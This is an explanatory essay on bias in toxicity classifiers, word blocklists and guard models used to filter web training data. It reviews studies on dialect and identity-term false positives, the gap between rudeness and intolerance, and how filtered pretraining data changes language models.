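*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes an early toxicity classifier at Jigsaw that gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. The researchers traced the mistake to the training data of 127,820 Wikipedia comments, where "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

These two figures give a rough estimate of the percentage of comments containing "gay" that were toxic. In the researchers' test set, 9.6% of all comments were toxic. If the same was true of the training data, the estimate is 0.096 × 3 / 0.5, or 58%. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to other words.

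| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Estimated toxic share of comments with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

Suppose a classifier could use only the fact that a comment contained "gay". The score with the lowest average loss would be 0.58, above the common threshold of 0.5. Other words in a comment can lower the score, but "I", "am", "a" and "man" provide little evidence of whether a comment is toxic. The model could learn to tell "gay" as an insult from "gay" as a description, but only if its training data included enough harmless examples.

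This bias arose because the data contained too few ordinary mentions of gay people. It does not require prejudiced annotators. Every label could be correct, since people on Wikipedia talk pages often did use "gay" as an insult.

### African American English

The labels themselves may be wrong for text in some dialects. African American English is a variety of English that many, but not all, Black Americans use, as do some other people. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined tweets labelled by Davidson's team in 2017 and by Founta's team. The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a model built from tweets with known locations and US census data. The more likely a tweet was to be in African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the first dataset (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive"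 in the second (0.35).

The researchers then trained a classifier on each dataset and compared its mistakes on held-out tweets.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson data: wrongly classified as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta data: wrongly classified as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Davidson data: offensive or hateful, but classified as neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
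| Davidson data: overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |

The Davidson classifier was more accurate on African American English even though it wrongly flagged almost half of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect. Annotators had labelled most of the tweets in the dialect offensive, so the classifier could match most of their labels by flagging nearly everything. A developer who compared only accuracy would conclude that the classifier served Black users better.

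These false positive rates may understate the problem because the researchers treated the annotators' labels as correct. Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although speakers of the dialect consider both sentences harmless. If an annotator wrongly labels such a sentence offensive and the classifier agrees, the researchers count the classifier's error as a correct answer.

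Sap's team ran the Davidson classifier on two other collections of tweets to see how the bias carried over. It gave tweets in African American English an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, against 18.5% for white-aligned English. The gap was smaller when the researchers grouped tweets by the race users reported in a survey, at 20.0% for Black users and 13.5% for white users. The second comparison is probably the fairer test of how the classifier treats Black people in general, because it includes their tweets in standard English and does not use a tweet's words to assign it to a group. The researchers acknowledge that both comparisons assume the average tweet is equally toxic in both groups.

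*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) similarly found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets. Detectors also misread styles of speech other than dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a study in which a tool scored many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Some drag queens trade mock insults to cope with real hostility, and the tool could not recognise that they were joking.

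### Measuring bias across groups

A filter normally applies one threshold to everyone, so it can be biased even if the classifier ranks comments perfectly within each group. Borkan's team at Jigsaw designed a measure to detect this, called BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative"). AUC is the chance that a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one. In BPSN AUC, the harmless comments all mention a particular group and the toxic ones come from the rest of the data. The invented scores below show how it works.

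| | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that mention gay people | 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 |
| All other comments | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 |

Within each row, every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, so the ordinary AUC is 1 in both. BPSN AUC compares the three harmless comments in the first row with the three toxic comments in the second, which gives nine pairs. The toxic comment at 0.4 scores higher than one harmless comment, the one at 0.6 scores higher than two, and the one at 0.9 scores higher than all three. Six of the nine pairs are in the correct order, so the BPSN AUC is 0.67.

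A low value means no single threshold works well for everyone. At 0.3, the filter catches all six toxic comments but also flags two of the three harmless comments that mention gay people. At 0.75, it flags no harmless comments but misses two of the toxic comments in the second row.

Borkan and colleagues tested the first version of Perspective's toxicity classifier on 77,000 simple sentences made from templates. For "gay", the ordinary AUC was 0.98, but the BPSN AUC, which compares harmless sentences containing the word with toxic sentences without it, was 0.57. For "homosexual", the BPSN AUC was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with that word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not.

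### What filters remove from web corpora

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that had not gone through the word blocklist, and found that the blocklist disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. Documents in African American or Hispanic English were several times as likely to be removed as those in white American English. The list includes "sex" as well as slurs that some Black and gay people have reclaimed. It was originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, where a false positive barely affects the user.

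*Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in 12 open training corpora, and that most automatic filters were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American English. Filters probably explain only part of the dialect's rarity, because people use it more in speech and on social media than on the kinds of web pages in these corpora.

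Soldaini and colleagues, who developed Dolma, checked their toxicity filter for dialect bias, which few other developers have done. They compared the share of comments that the filter marked as toxic in English from different countries, at a range of thresholds. This comparison is useful for varieties such as Indian or Nigerian English, but it cannot reveal a bias against a dialect within the United States. Flag rates alone also do not separate mistakes from real differences in toxicity.

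Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how seven filters affect the representation of women and of people with non-Western backgrounds. They took five samples of about 103,000 English web documents each and used Wikidata, a public database, to identify the people named in them. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed. The "post-colonial" group includes ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

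| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter, based on Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
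| Quality filter, based on OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

C4's word list removed documents associated with Western women almost twice as often as those associated with Western men, and Dolma's classifier removed them three times as often. The quality filters, which keep documents that resemble a trusted source, removed far more text, including a larger share of the men's documents than of the women's.

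Women made up only 21.5% of the people mentioned before any filtering. C4's word list would reduce that share to about 21.2%, while the OpenWebText quality filter would raise it to about 24.7%. For a developer concerned only with how often a corpus mentions women, the quality filter and the web itself therefore matter more than the toxicity filter.

The quality filters cannot replace toxicity filters, though. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences, but 69% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

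Counting removals does not show how many were mistakes. The most commonly removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor, which was not among their five most common occupations in the unfiltered data. Some of the gap therefore comes from sexual content that many developers would want to remove. Other removals look like mistakes. The words that most often triggered C4's list included "dick", so the filter may have removed text about some men because they were named Dick. The phrase "married to" was among the most frequent matches for Hatebase, which is meant to be a list of hate speech.

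The study also counts only people with a Wikidata entry, so its figures would leave out a sentence about a lesbian couple without entries, whether or not the filter removed it.

### The 2026 audit

For a broader audit in June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues searched web documents for general mentions of gender and region as well as for named people. They tested four filters (C4's word list, the Hatebase list, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT) and three guard models (Llama Guard, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard).

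The guard models agreed with C4's word list more than one might expect, given that they are thousands of times more complex. Cohen's kappa with the list was 0.50 for both Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, but only 0.25 for Llama Guard. Qwen3Guard agreed less with Llama Guard (0.30) than with the list. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guard model. The agreement with C4's list does not show that guard models simply look for listed words, since the list and a guard model might both flag a sentence about pornography for good reason.

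The table shows how often each system flagged sentences that mentioned different groups.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 66.9% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 18.6% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
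| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 18.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 52.9% |

C4's word list and all three guard models flagged sentences about transgender people roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as those about cisgender people, and flagged sentences about women more often than those about men. But Hatebase flagged fewer sentences about transgender people than about cisgender people, and Dolma's classifier showed little difference between the two. Two of the guard models also flagged sentences about non-binary people less often than those about men.

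These rates are so high because, according to the researchers, at least one of the four filters had flagged each of the 72,659 sentences in this comparison. So the 76.8% figure does not mean that C4's word list would remove three quarters of all sentences about transgender people.

Selecting sentences this way can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose two groups are each mentioned in 10,000 sentences, and the word list flags 100 sentences about each group. A second filter flags another 100 about the first group but only 25 about the second. Among the flagged sentences, the word list's rate is 50% for the first group (100 of 200) and 80% for the second (100 of 125), although it flagged 1% of all the sentences about each group. The guard models' rates could rise in the same way, because two of them often agree with the word list.

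The sample also seems to include sentences that passed all four filters, contrary to its description. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but for men they add up to 77%. A random sample of all sentences that mention each group would avoid both problems.

The most extreme result was for sentences that mentioned Central America. Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7% of them and Llama Guard 95.9%, while Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%. The paper gives only a minimum of 50 sentences per region, but Hatebase's rate of 0.2% requires at least about 400 for Central America. These could still come from a small number of websites. C4's word list, which consists mainly of sexual terms, flagged 99.3% of them, so many may be from pornography or escort advertisements. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the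 guard models would treat a news report from Guatemala.

Qwen3Guard flagged 61.5% of sentences about Northern America, 37.9% of those about Western Europe and 32.1% of those about Southern Asia, so the regional results do not fit a simple division between the West and everywhere else.

For the audit, two linguistics students also decided whether they would remove each of 500 sentences, considering both the harm of keeping it and the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by filters and 91.3% of those flagged by guard models. One that they would have kept was a review that called a character a "drag queen" and compared her to the activist Sylvia Rivera.

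These percentages are not general error rates, because the researchers deliberately included more sentences on which the systems disagreed, which probably left out many of the clearest cases. The two students agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences, but their kappa was only 0.46. Annotators may also want to keep a sentence without finding it harmless. One sentence in the sample accused the Democratic Party of letting in "massive numbers of foreigners" to win votes. All three guard models flagged it. An annotator wanted to keep it to preserve a political viewpoint in the corpus, though someone else might reasonably call it hostile to immigrants.

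The audit is good evidence that filters and guard models disagree with each other and with at least two thoughtful readers. It is weaker evidence that the filters and models make more mistakes about transgender people and women, because the researchers did not compare error rates on harmless sentences for each group.

### Do the remedies work?

Balancing the training data is the remedy with the best evidence. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 texts from Wikipedia articles that used identity words such as "gay" harmlessly. They matched the new texts to the lengths of existing comments, because short comments were more often toxic. They measured bias by adding up the differences between each identity word's false positive rate and the overall rate. This total fell by 29%, while the AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia texts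 did not help.

This is a large effect for adding less than 4% to the training data, and nobody had to label the new texts. Jigsaw used the method for later versions of Perspective. On template sentences, Borkan and colleagues found that BPSN AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual". Results also improved for most groups on short real comments, but hardly changed when longer comments were included. They did not improve for comments about Black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no data. The method therefore seems to work mainly for the words and text lengths that developers think to include. It would be harder to apply to a dialect, because encyclopedia articles contain almost no African American English.

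For dialect, Sap and colleagues tried changing the annotators' instructions. They collected five judgements on each of 1,351 tweets, with a different group of annotators for each of three versions of the task. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw its likely dialect, and a third had to consider the author's likely race. The table shows the share of judgements on tweets in African American English that were a definite "yes".

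| Question | Tweet only | With dialect | With race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

The instructions clearly changed the labels, although the effect of dialect on the second question was not statistically significant. It is less clear whether they made the labels more accurate. Three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. Sap's team did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the effect on a classifier's false positives is unknown.

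Another proposal is to choose different annotators. Hartmann and colleagues want affected communities to help define toxicity, and want developers to publish information about who labelled the data. They point out that outsiders can measure Perspective's bias against African American English but cannot find out whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of text caused it. The case for involving these communities is strong when a label depends on knowing how they use a word, but it is hard to say how much this would reduce errors. In their later study of annotators' beliefs, Sap and colleagues found that people with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call posts in African American English racist. The correlation was only 0.09, so screening out such annotators would probably make little difference to how these posts are labelled. It might matter much more for anti-Black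 posts, where the link was far stronger.

Finally, developers can report error rates for each group. This would have exposed the gap that did not show in overall accuracy on the Davidson data, though reporting a gap does not fix it. Reliable rates require enough labelled text from each group. With 100 harmless sentences from a group and a false positive rate of 10%, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way; with 1,000 it is about two. Small samples also tend to exaggerate the gap between the best- and worst-served groups, because chance raises the measured error rates of some groups and lowers those of others.

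Reporting only false positives can be misleading. A detector that does not understand Amharic may flag nothing in it. Its false positive rate for Amharic would then be zero, but it would not protect Amharic speakers at all. Sabadin and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they tested five open systems in eleven languages. The language a system handled worst could look like the one it treated most fairly when only false positives were counted.

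### Hate that the filter misses

People in these groups might reasonably worry more about missed hate speech than about false positives, because they are often the targets of the abuse the filters are supposed to catch. Sabadin and colleagues cite an Amnesty International report that Meta's moderation failed to deal properly with posts targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. In such cases, a missed post can do far more harm than a wrongly removed one.

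Making filters more lenient towards any text that mentions a minority would therefore be a bad way to fix the bias. In Civil Comments, more than a quarter of the comments about gay people were toxic, and a developer who exempted such comments from filtering would keep all of that abuse. Raising the threshold for all text would also let more abuse through, as the invented scores above illustrate.

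Sabadin's team, two of whose three members work for the Swedish company Tuteliq, argue that both kinds of error have the same cause. A detector that relies on vocabulary will flag a reclaimed slur and miss a politely worded threat. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language they tested, the system was worse than native speakers at telling harmful sentences from similar-looking harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

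It is less certain whether the same communities suffer from both errors. The researchers acknowledge that most evidence of over-flagging concerns dialects of English, while most evidence of missed hate concerns languages with little training data. In their own tests, only one system made both kinds of error most often in the same language. Borkan's team found that Perspective rarely scored explicit attacks on the listed groups too low, because the identity words raised the scores of toxic and harmless sentences alike. Such a classifier is more likely to miss polite or coded abuse.

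Filtering distorts the training data about a group when it removes harmless text or keeps hateful text, and C4's filtering did both. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* describes audits which found that C4 had lost harmless text about LGBT people but kept material from white supremacist and anti-trans sites. A shorter blocklist would have saved some of the harmless text, but it would not have removed any of those sites.

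## Whether removing offensive words makes text civil

Tillmann and colleagues present their detectors as a way to make language models "civil", and call RoBERTa's insult about Persian people "unacceptable in civil discourse". Being civil can mean having good manners, which includes not swearing, and a program that looks for offensive words mainly checks for this. But being civil can also mean treating other people as equals with the same rights.

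### Manners and respect

Papacharissi (2004), in *Democracy online*, distinguished politeness from civility in a study of political newsgroups, an early kind of internet forum. Politeness means etiquette, while civility means respect for democracy and for other people's place in it. A message is uncivil if it threatens democracy or other people's rights, or if it stereotypes a group. A driver who cuts someone off on the motorway is rude, but not necessarily uncivil.

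*Beyond Incivility* (Rossini, 2022) makes a similar distinction with different terms. It uses "incivility" for a rude tone and "intolerance" for content that attacks people's rights or demeans them for characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. Hate speech is one kind of intolerance. Papacharissi's "uncivil" is therefore close to Rossini's "intolerant", and the plainer words for the two faults are "rude" and "intolerant".

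Under Rossini's definition, a comment is merely rude if removing the vulgar word or insult would make it civil without changing its substance. The table applies this test to four sentences. One is Rossini's example of intolerance, the claim that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote, and the other three are invented.

| | Tolerant | Intolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | "People on welfare should be allowed to vote." | "People on welfare should not be allowed to vote." |
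| Rude | "People on welfare should be allowed to f*cking vote." | "People on welfare should not be allowed to f*cking vote." |

Deleting the swear word from each rude sentence produces the polite one above it, with the same position on voting. A profanity filter would discard both rude sentences, including the one that defends poor people's right to vote, and keep the polite proposal to take that right away.

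Rudeness and intolerance often occur separately in real discussions. Papacharissi had two coders read 268 newsgroup messages, many of them about the Kosovo war. They found 59 rude messages, 38 intolerant ones, and 80 that were at least one of the two, so 42 were rude but not intolerant and 21 were intolerant but polite. One of those 21 was a long manifesto for white supremacy without a rude word. Papacharissi calls this "impeccable incivility" and considers it more dangerous than rudeness, partly because people often apologised for being rude but never for being intolerant.

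The count of intolerant messages may be too high because the coders' rules were broad. Calling an opponent a "liberal" could count as a stereotype. A rant that described people complaining about petrol prices as spoiled consumers who drive large cars also counted as one, although Papacharissi thought it did no harm and most readers seemed unoffended.

### The argument behind a civility filter

Developers rarely spell out why removing offensive words should make a model civil. The reasoning seems to be:

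- Profanity is uncivil.
- Uncivil text harms discussion.
- Removing profanity therefore improves discussion, and a model trained on the remaining text will be more civil.

The argument that profanity is uncivil and that incivility does harm works only if "uncivil" means the same thing in both claims. Hardly anyone would dispute that profanity is uncivil in the sense of "rude", but someone has to show that rudeness does harm. If "uncivil" means "intolerant", the harm is easier to accept, but a great deal of profanity is not intolerant.

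### Do offensive words identify uncivil text?

Rossini cites research in which people considered name-calling and vulgarity highly uncivil, but not a pejorative tone. But swearing is only one way to be rude. In Papacharissi's sample, 14 of the 59 rude messages contained vulgar expressions, even though the coders counted words as mild as "damn" and "hell". Two thirds of the rude messages used sarcasm, capital letters or a snappy tone. A perfect filter for swear words would have caught 14 of the 80 rude or intolerant messages, and none of the 21 that were intolerant but polite.

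Removing all rude comments would do little to lower the share of intolerant ones. Rossini had coders classify 12,330 Brazilian comments on political news from 2015, some from Facebook and some from news sites. They judged 37.8% to be rude and 7.8% intolerant, and 48% of the intolerant comments had a civil tone. A filter that removed every rude comment and nothing else would delete about 4,660 comments, of which only about 500 were intolerant. About 460 intolerant comments would remain among the other 7,670, so their share would fall only from 7.8% to 6.0%.

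Detectors are also far from perfect at finding political incivility. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study by Gervais and colleagues (2025) in which Perspective's best F1 on tweets from the US Congress was 0.33. A detector with that score might find 80% of the uncivil tweets, but only about 21% of the tweets it flagged would then be uncivil. How poor the score is depends on how common incivility was. If a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, a program that flagged every tweet would also score 0.33.

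Politicians have reason to avoid swear words in public, which may explain part of the result. A vocabulary-based detector would not flag a tweet saying that an opponent's voters are not real Americans. Researchers still use Perspective on this kind of text. Motte, who studied offensive tweets by members of Congress from 2017 to 2022, used Perspective's toxicity score as the main measure. Motte also had a language model code the tweets using a definition that was written for political speech and excluded respectful criticism.

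Larger models have a similar weakness. TU Ilmenau's *New publication in Communication Methods and Measures* (2025) summarises a test of BERT, GPT-4 and Llama 3 on more than 24,000 German social media comments about politicians. The models were good at flagging open insults and vulgarity but often missed stereotyping and discrimination. Newer models may do better.

Developers who want to detect both impolite style and intolerant substance need training data that labels them separately. *A Closer Look at Multidimensional Online Political Incivility* provides 13,000 US political tweets labelled this way. The task was difficult for the classifiers tested in the paper, because it often requires understanding the social context.

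### Does rude text harm discussion?

Perspective's definition of toxicity assumes that rude comments make people leave. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested what happens when toxic comments are hidden. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, the extension hid every post and comment with a toxicity score above 0.3 from a randomly chosen group, who weren't told when the hiding began. This removed 7% of what they would have seen.

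These users spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9%, and saw 27% fewer advertisements there. Time on YouTube also fell, while the change on Twitter was too small to distinguish from chance. If toxicity drove readers away, time on these sites should have risen. The users spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other social sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing.

The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that toxic posts make the average social media user leave. It is much weaker evidence about people whom abuse has already driven away, since they could not have taken part. Most participants came through advertisements on Twitter and were heavy users. The experiment mainly measured how long people read, not whether they felt able to speak. The number of posts and reactions fell slightly on Facebook and did not clearly change on Twitter.

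People may also stay longer without enjoying what they read, since someone who dislikes an insult may still open the comments to see who replied. The researchers investigated this in a second experiment with about 4,000 people, who each copied out one of four posts. In one post, the writer professed to hate Black people, and the mild version was "I hate Mondays". Another post was "You are a f*cking moron", with "You are very misguided" as the mild version. The researchers recorded who opened the comments, how entertaining people found the posts, and how much pay they wanted for copying out 100 more.

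| Compared with the mild version | Hateful post | Profane insult |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective score | 0.80, up from 0.29 | 0.98, up from 0.28 |
| Readers who opened the comments | 9.4 points more | 2.8 points more (not significant) |
| Pay wanted for 100 more posts | $0.62 more | $0.03 more (not significant) |
| Entertainment rating out of 100 | 24, down from 35 | 39, up from 34 |

Readers were more likely to open the comments under the hateful post, but they found it less entertaining and wanted more money to read others like it. The profane insult amused them slightly and had no measurable negative effect. Perspective still scored the profane insult higher, so a filter with a threshold of 0.9 would have removed it and kept the hateful post, which readers minded more.

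The comparison used only one post of each kind, and the difference in pay was no longer significant among people who had passed all the comprehension checks. The readers saw a stranger being called a moron, and would presumably have found it less amusing if they had been the target. The profane post was also an insult, so the experiment cannot show how people react to swearing that isn't aimed at anyone.

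Other evidence suggests that rudeness and serious discussion often go together. In Rossini's data, the odds that a comment was rude were about 30% higher when it disagreed with others and about 61% higher when it gave reasons for an opinion. This doesn't mean that rudeness improves an argument, since people who care strongly about a subject may be more likely both to give reasons and to lose their temper. A filter that removed the rude comments would also remove many of the reasoned ones.

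### The case for good manners

A company has good reasons to keep swearing out of its products even if swearing does little harm to public debate. A customer who asks a bank's chatbot about a late payment has not agreed to be sworn at, and neither has an employee whose employer requires them to use an assistant. Parents may also want products that don't swear at their children. These users lose almost nothing when swearing is removed, because the bank's reply is just as informative without it.

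The public seems to value restraint in official settings too. Motte cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 70% of Americans said elected officials should avoid aggressive language. *The Dynamics of Political Incivility on Twitter* cites earlier research linking dissatisfaction with political institutions to seeing politicians be uncivil to each other.

Insults can also silence people. Papacharissi cites a study of an Indian newsgroup in which hostile exchanges often intimidated people or deterred them from joining in. Research that Rossini reviews found that heated debate attracts people who enjoy conflict and puts off those who avoid it. An average can hide this difference, because the extra time that people who enjoy conflict spend online offsets the silence of the others. Papacharissi came across only five messages signed by women in the sample. Hostility may be one reason, although far fewer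 women than men may have used these newsgroups anyway.

Hostility also spreads. In the browser experiment, when the extension hid other people's toxic posts, users' own posts became about 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. Gao, Qin and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *A Crisis of Civility* that political conversations that start out uncivil tend to become more so. These findings are stronger evidence that incivility harms discussion than the findings about time spent. But they concern toxicity or incivility in general, so they do not show that mild swearing has the same effect.

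### What polite text leaves out

People swear for reasons other than contempt. They swear when they hurt themselves, to make a joke funnier, or to show friends that they can be informal. Removing such sentences from a training corpus leaves a model with fewer examples of how people talk when they are in pain or at ease.

Hostile posts may even have some social value for their readers. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 664 people used a similar extension for six weeks. People whose extension hid toxic posts felt lonelier afterwards, and their symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse. Hiding the same share of posts at random had no such effect. The researchers think that toxic posts often tell people what their friends and political allies are arguing about. Most of the hidden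 political posts with a clear affiliation came from the reader's own side.

This surprising result needs replication, and the researchers say it does not make moderation pointless, because online hate speech contributes to violence against minorities. They suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to read them. The study concerns contact between people, so it does not justify insults from a chatbot.

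Rules of politeness can also protect the powerful. Rossini points out that people in power have called protests uncivil to discredit them. Suppose tenants hand out a leaflet that reads "Fix the f*cking heating", and their landlord publishes a courteous notice that families from certain countries need not apply. A profanity filter would remove the leaflet and keep the notice. The tenants could have written more politely, but the swearing conveys their frustration at having been cold for so long and having already asked politely many times. Anger does not excuse everything, though, and a protest slogan can itself be intolerant.

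It is reasonable to require a product's replies to be polite, but politeness is a much weaker reason to delete other people's writing from training data. A bank can decide how its chatbot addresses customers, but it has less reason to exclude an angry tenant's writing from the data used to train the underlying model.

### What developers tell their models

Jonker and Gomstyn describe removing offensive content as central to making models "safe, inclusive and unbiased". Removing swear words alone doesn't make a model any of these things, since the landlord's notice would pass a profanity filter. The business reasons for filtering are more convincing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm as a goal, alongside preventing serious harm to people. A chatbot that swears at a customer could damage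 a company's reputation without seriously harming anyone.

OpenAI's February 2025 rules for its models, as listed in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, treat hate and abuse separately. One rule is to avoid hateful content directed at protected groups, and another is not to engage in abuse. Both concern what a text does to people, so a swear word would not obviously break either. A model still has to judge the setting, because the same swear word can be welcome in a joke between friends and out of place in a letter from a bank.

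A developer who still wants a filter could build Rossini's test into it. The program would mask the swear words in a flagged sentence and score the sentence again. If the score fell sharply, the sentence would probably be only rude, and the developer could keep it with the words masked. If the score stayed high, the sentence would need closer attention. The test would fail with a detector that relies mainly on vocabulary, because the detector would give both sentences about people on welfare a low score once the swear words were masked, even though one defends the right to vote and the other denies it.

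## How filtered training data changes a model

The usual argument for filtering training data is that a language model reproduces the insults in its training text, so removing them should make it less offensive. Offensive text makes up only a few percent of most web corpora, so the model should lose little else. Researchers can test both claims by training one model on the full text and another on the filtered text. Training a large model twice is expensive, so most of the experiments below use models with about a billion parameters, far smaller than those behind current chatbots.

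### Early evidence of a cost

Welbl and colleagues (2021) and Albert Xu and colleagues (2021) found that detoxified models wrote less toxic text but became worse at modelling language by and about minorities, giving lower probabilities to ordinary sentences of that kind. One would expect this if toxicity classifiers wrongly flag harmless dialect and identity words. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, cite both papers when discussing known problems with filtering.

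Longpre and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on filtered data wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising toxicity. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filtered models also did worse at answering questions in most subject areas. The loss of recognition matters because many guard models start out as ordinary language models. Thorough filtering could therefore make a model more polite as a chatbot but less suitable for training into a guard model.

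### Filtering by word list and by classifier

*IF-GUIDE* directly tests ordinary filtering. The researchers trained four models from scratch, with 160 million to about a billion parameters, on a billion tokens of OpenWebText. For one version of each model, they removed every training example that contained a blocklisted word. For another, they removed every example that scored above 0.25 on Detoxify, the open classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments. They replaced the removed examples with clean text, so all versions trained on the same amount.

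Each model then generated 25 short continuations of each opening from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The table shows results for Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters. The three middle columns give the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation.

| Training | All openings | Harmless openings | All openings, implicit toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 59.1% | 33.5% | 56.3% | 18.7 |
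| Blocklist | 44.8% | 26.0% | 45.5% | 18.5 |
| Classifier | 35.7% | 20.1% | 41.0% | 18.6 |
| No filter, then direct preference optimization | 43.3% | 17.4% | 40.6% | 19.1 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. At a perplexity of 18.7, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among roughly 19 equally likely tokens.

Filtering with the classifier reduced the share of openings with a toxic continuation by 40%, and filtering with the blocklist reduced it by 24%. Neither filter made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Results were similar for the other three models. On the full set of openings, filtering with the classifier even worked better than direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies.

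The filtered model still wrote at least one toxic continuation for a fifth of the harmless openings, given 25 attempts at each. The 40% reduction also overstates the improvement, because Detoxify both filtered the training data and scored the results. The fourth column shows scores from a different classifier, built to detect implicit toxicity such as stereotypes. By those scores, the classifier filter reduced toxicity by 27% and the blocklist by 19%.

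That column is the closest evidence on whether removing profanity also reduces prejudice. It apparently does to some extent, perhaps because the two often occur in the same documents. But a blocklist removes slurs and hateful rants along with harmless swearing, so we can't tell from this result what removing harmless swearing alone would do. To find out, a researcher could remove harmless swearing from one copy of a corpus and hate speech from another, then train the same model on each.

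The steady perplexity does not contradict the 2021 findings about minority language, because *IF-GUIDE* measured perplexity only on text that Detoxify scored below 0.25. If Detoxify wrongly scores harmless sentences in a dialect higher than that, the test would leave them out and miss any damage to the model's ability to predict them.

### Does filtering reduce stereotypes?

A model that avoids insults can still favor stereotypes. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, studied this with a small BERT-like model trained on about 100 million words. Training it takes about 30 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, so the researchers could train it many times. The corpus includes speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia, but classifiers still marked 3.39% of its sentences as toxic or hateful.

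The researchers measured bias by giving the model pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one that contradicts it, and counting how often it found the stereotype more likely. An unbiased model would score 50%. They compared the original model with three others:

- Dropping all the toxic sentences clearly reduced bias and slightly harmed the model's grasp of language.
- Dropping the same number of harmless sentences did similar harm to its grasp of language, but bias did not fall as much.
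- Having a large language model, Llama 3.3, rewrite the toxic sentences slightly improved its grasp of language and reduced bias only a little.

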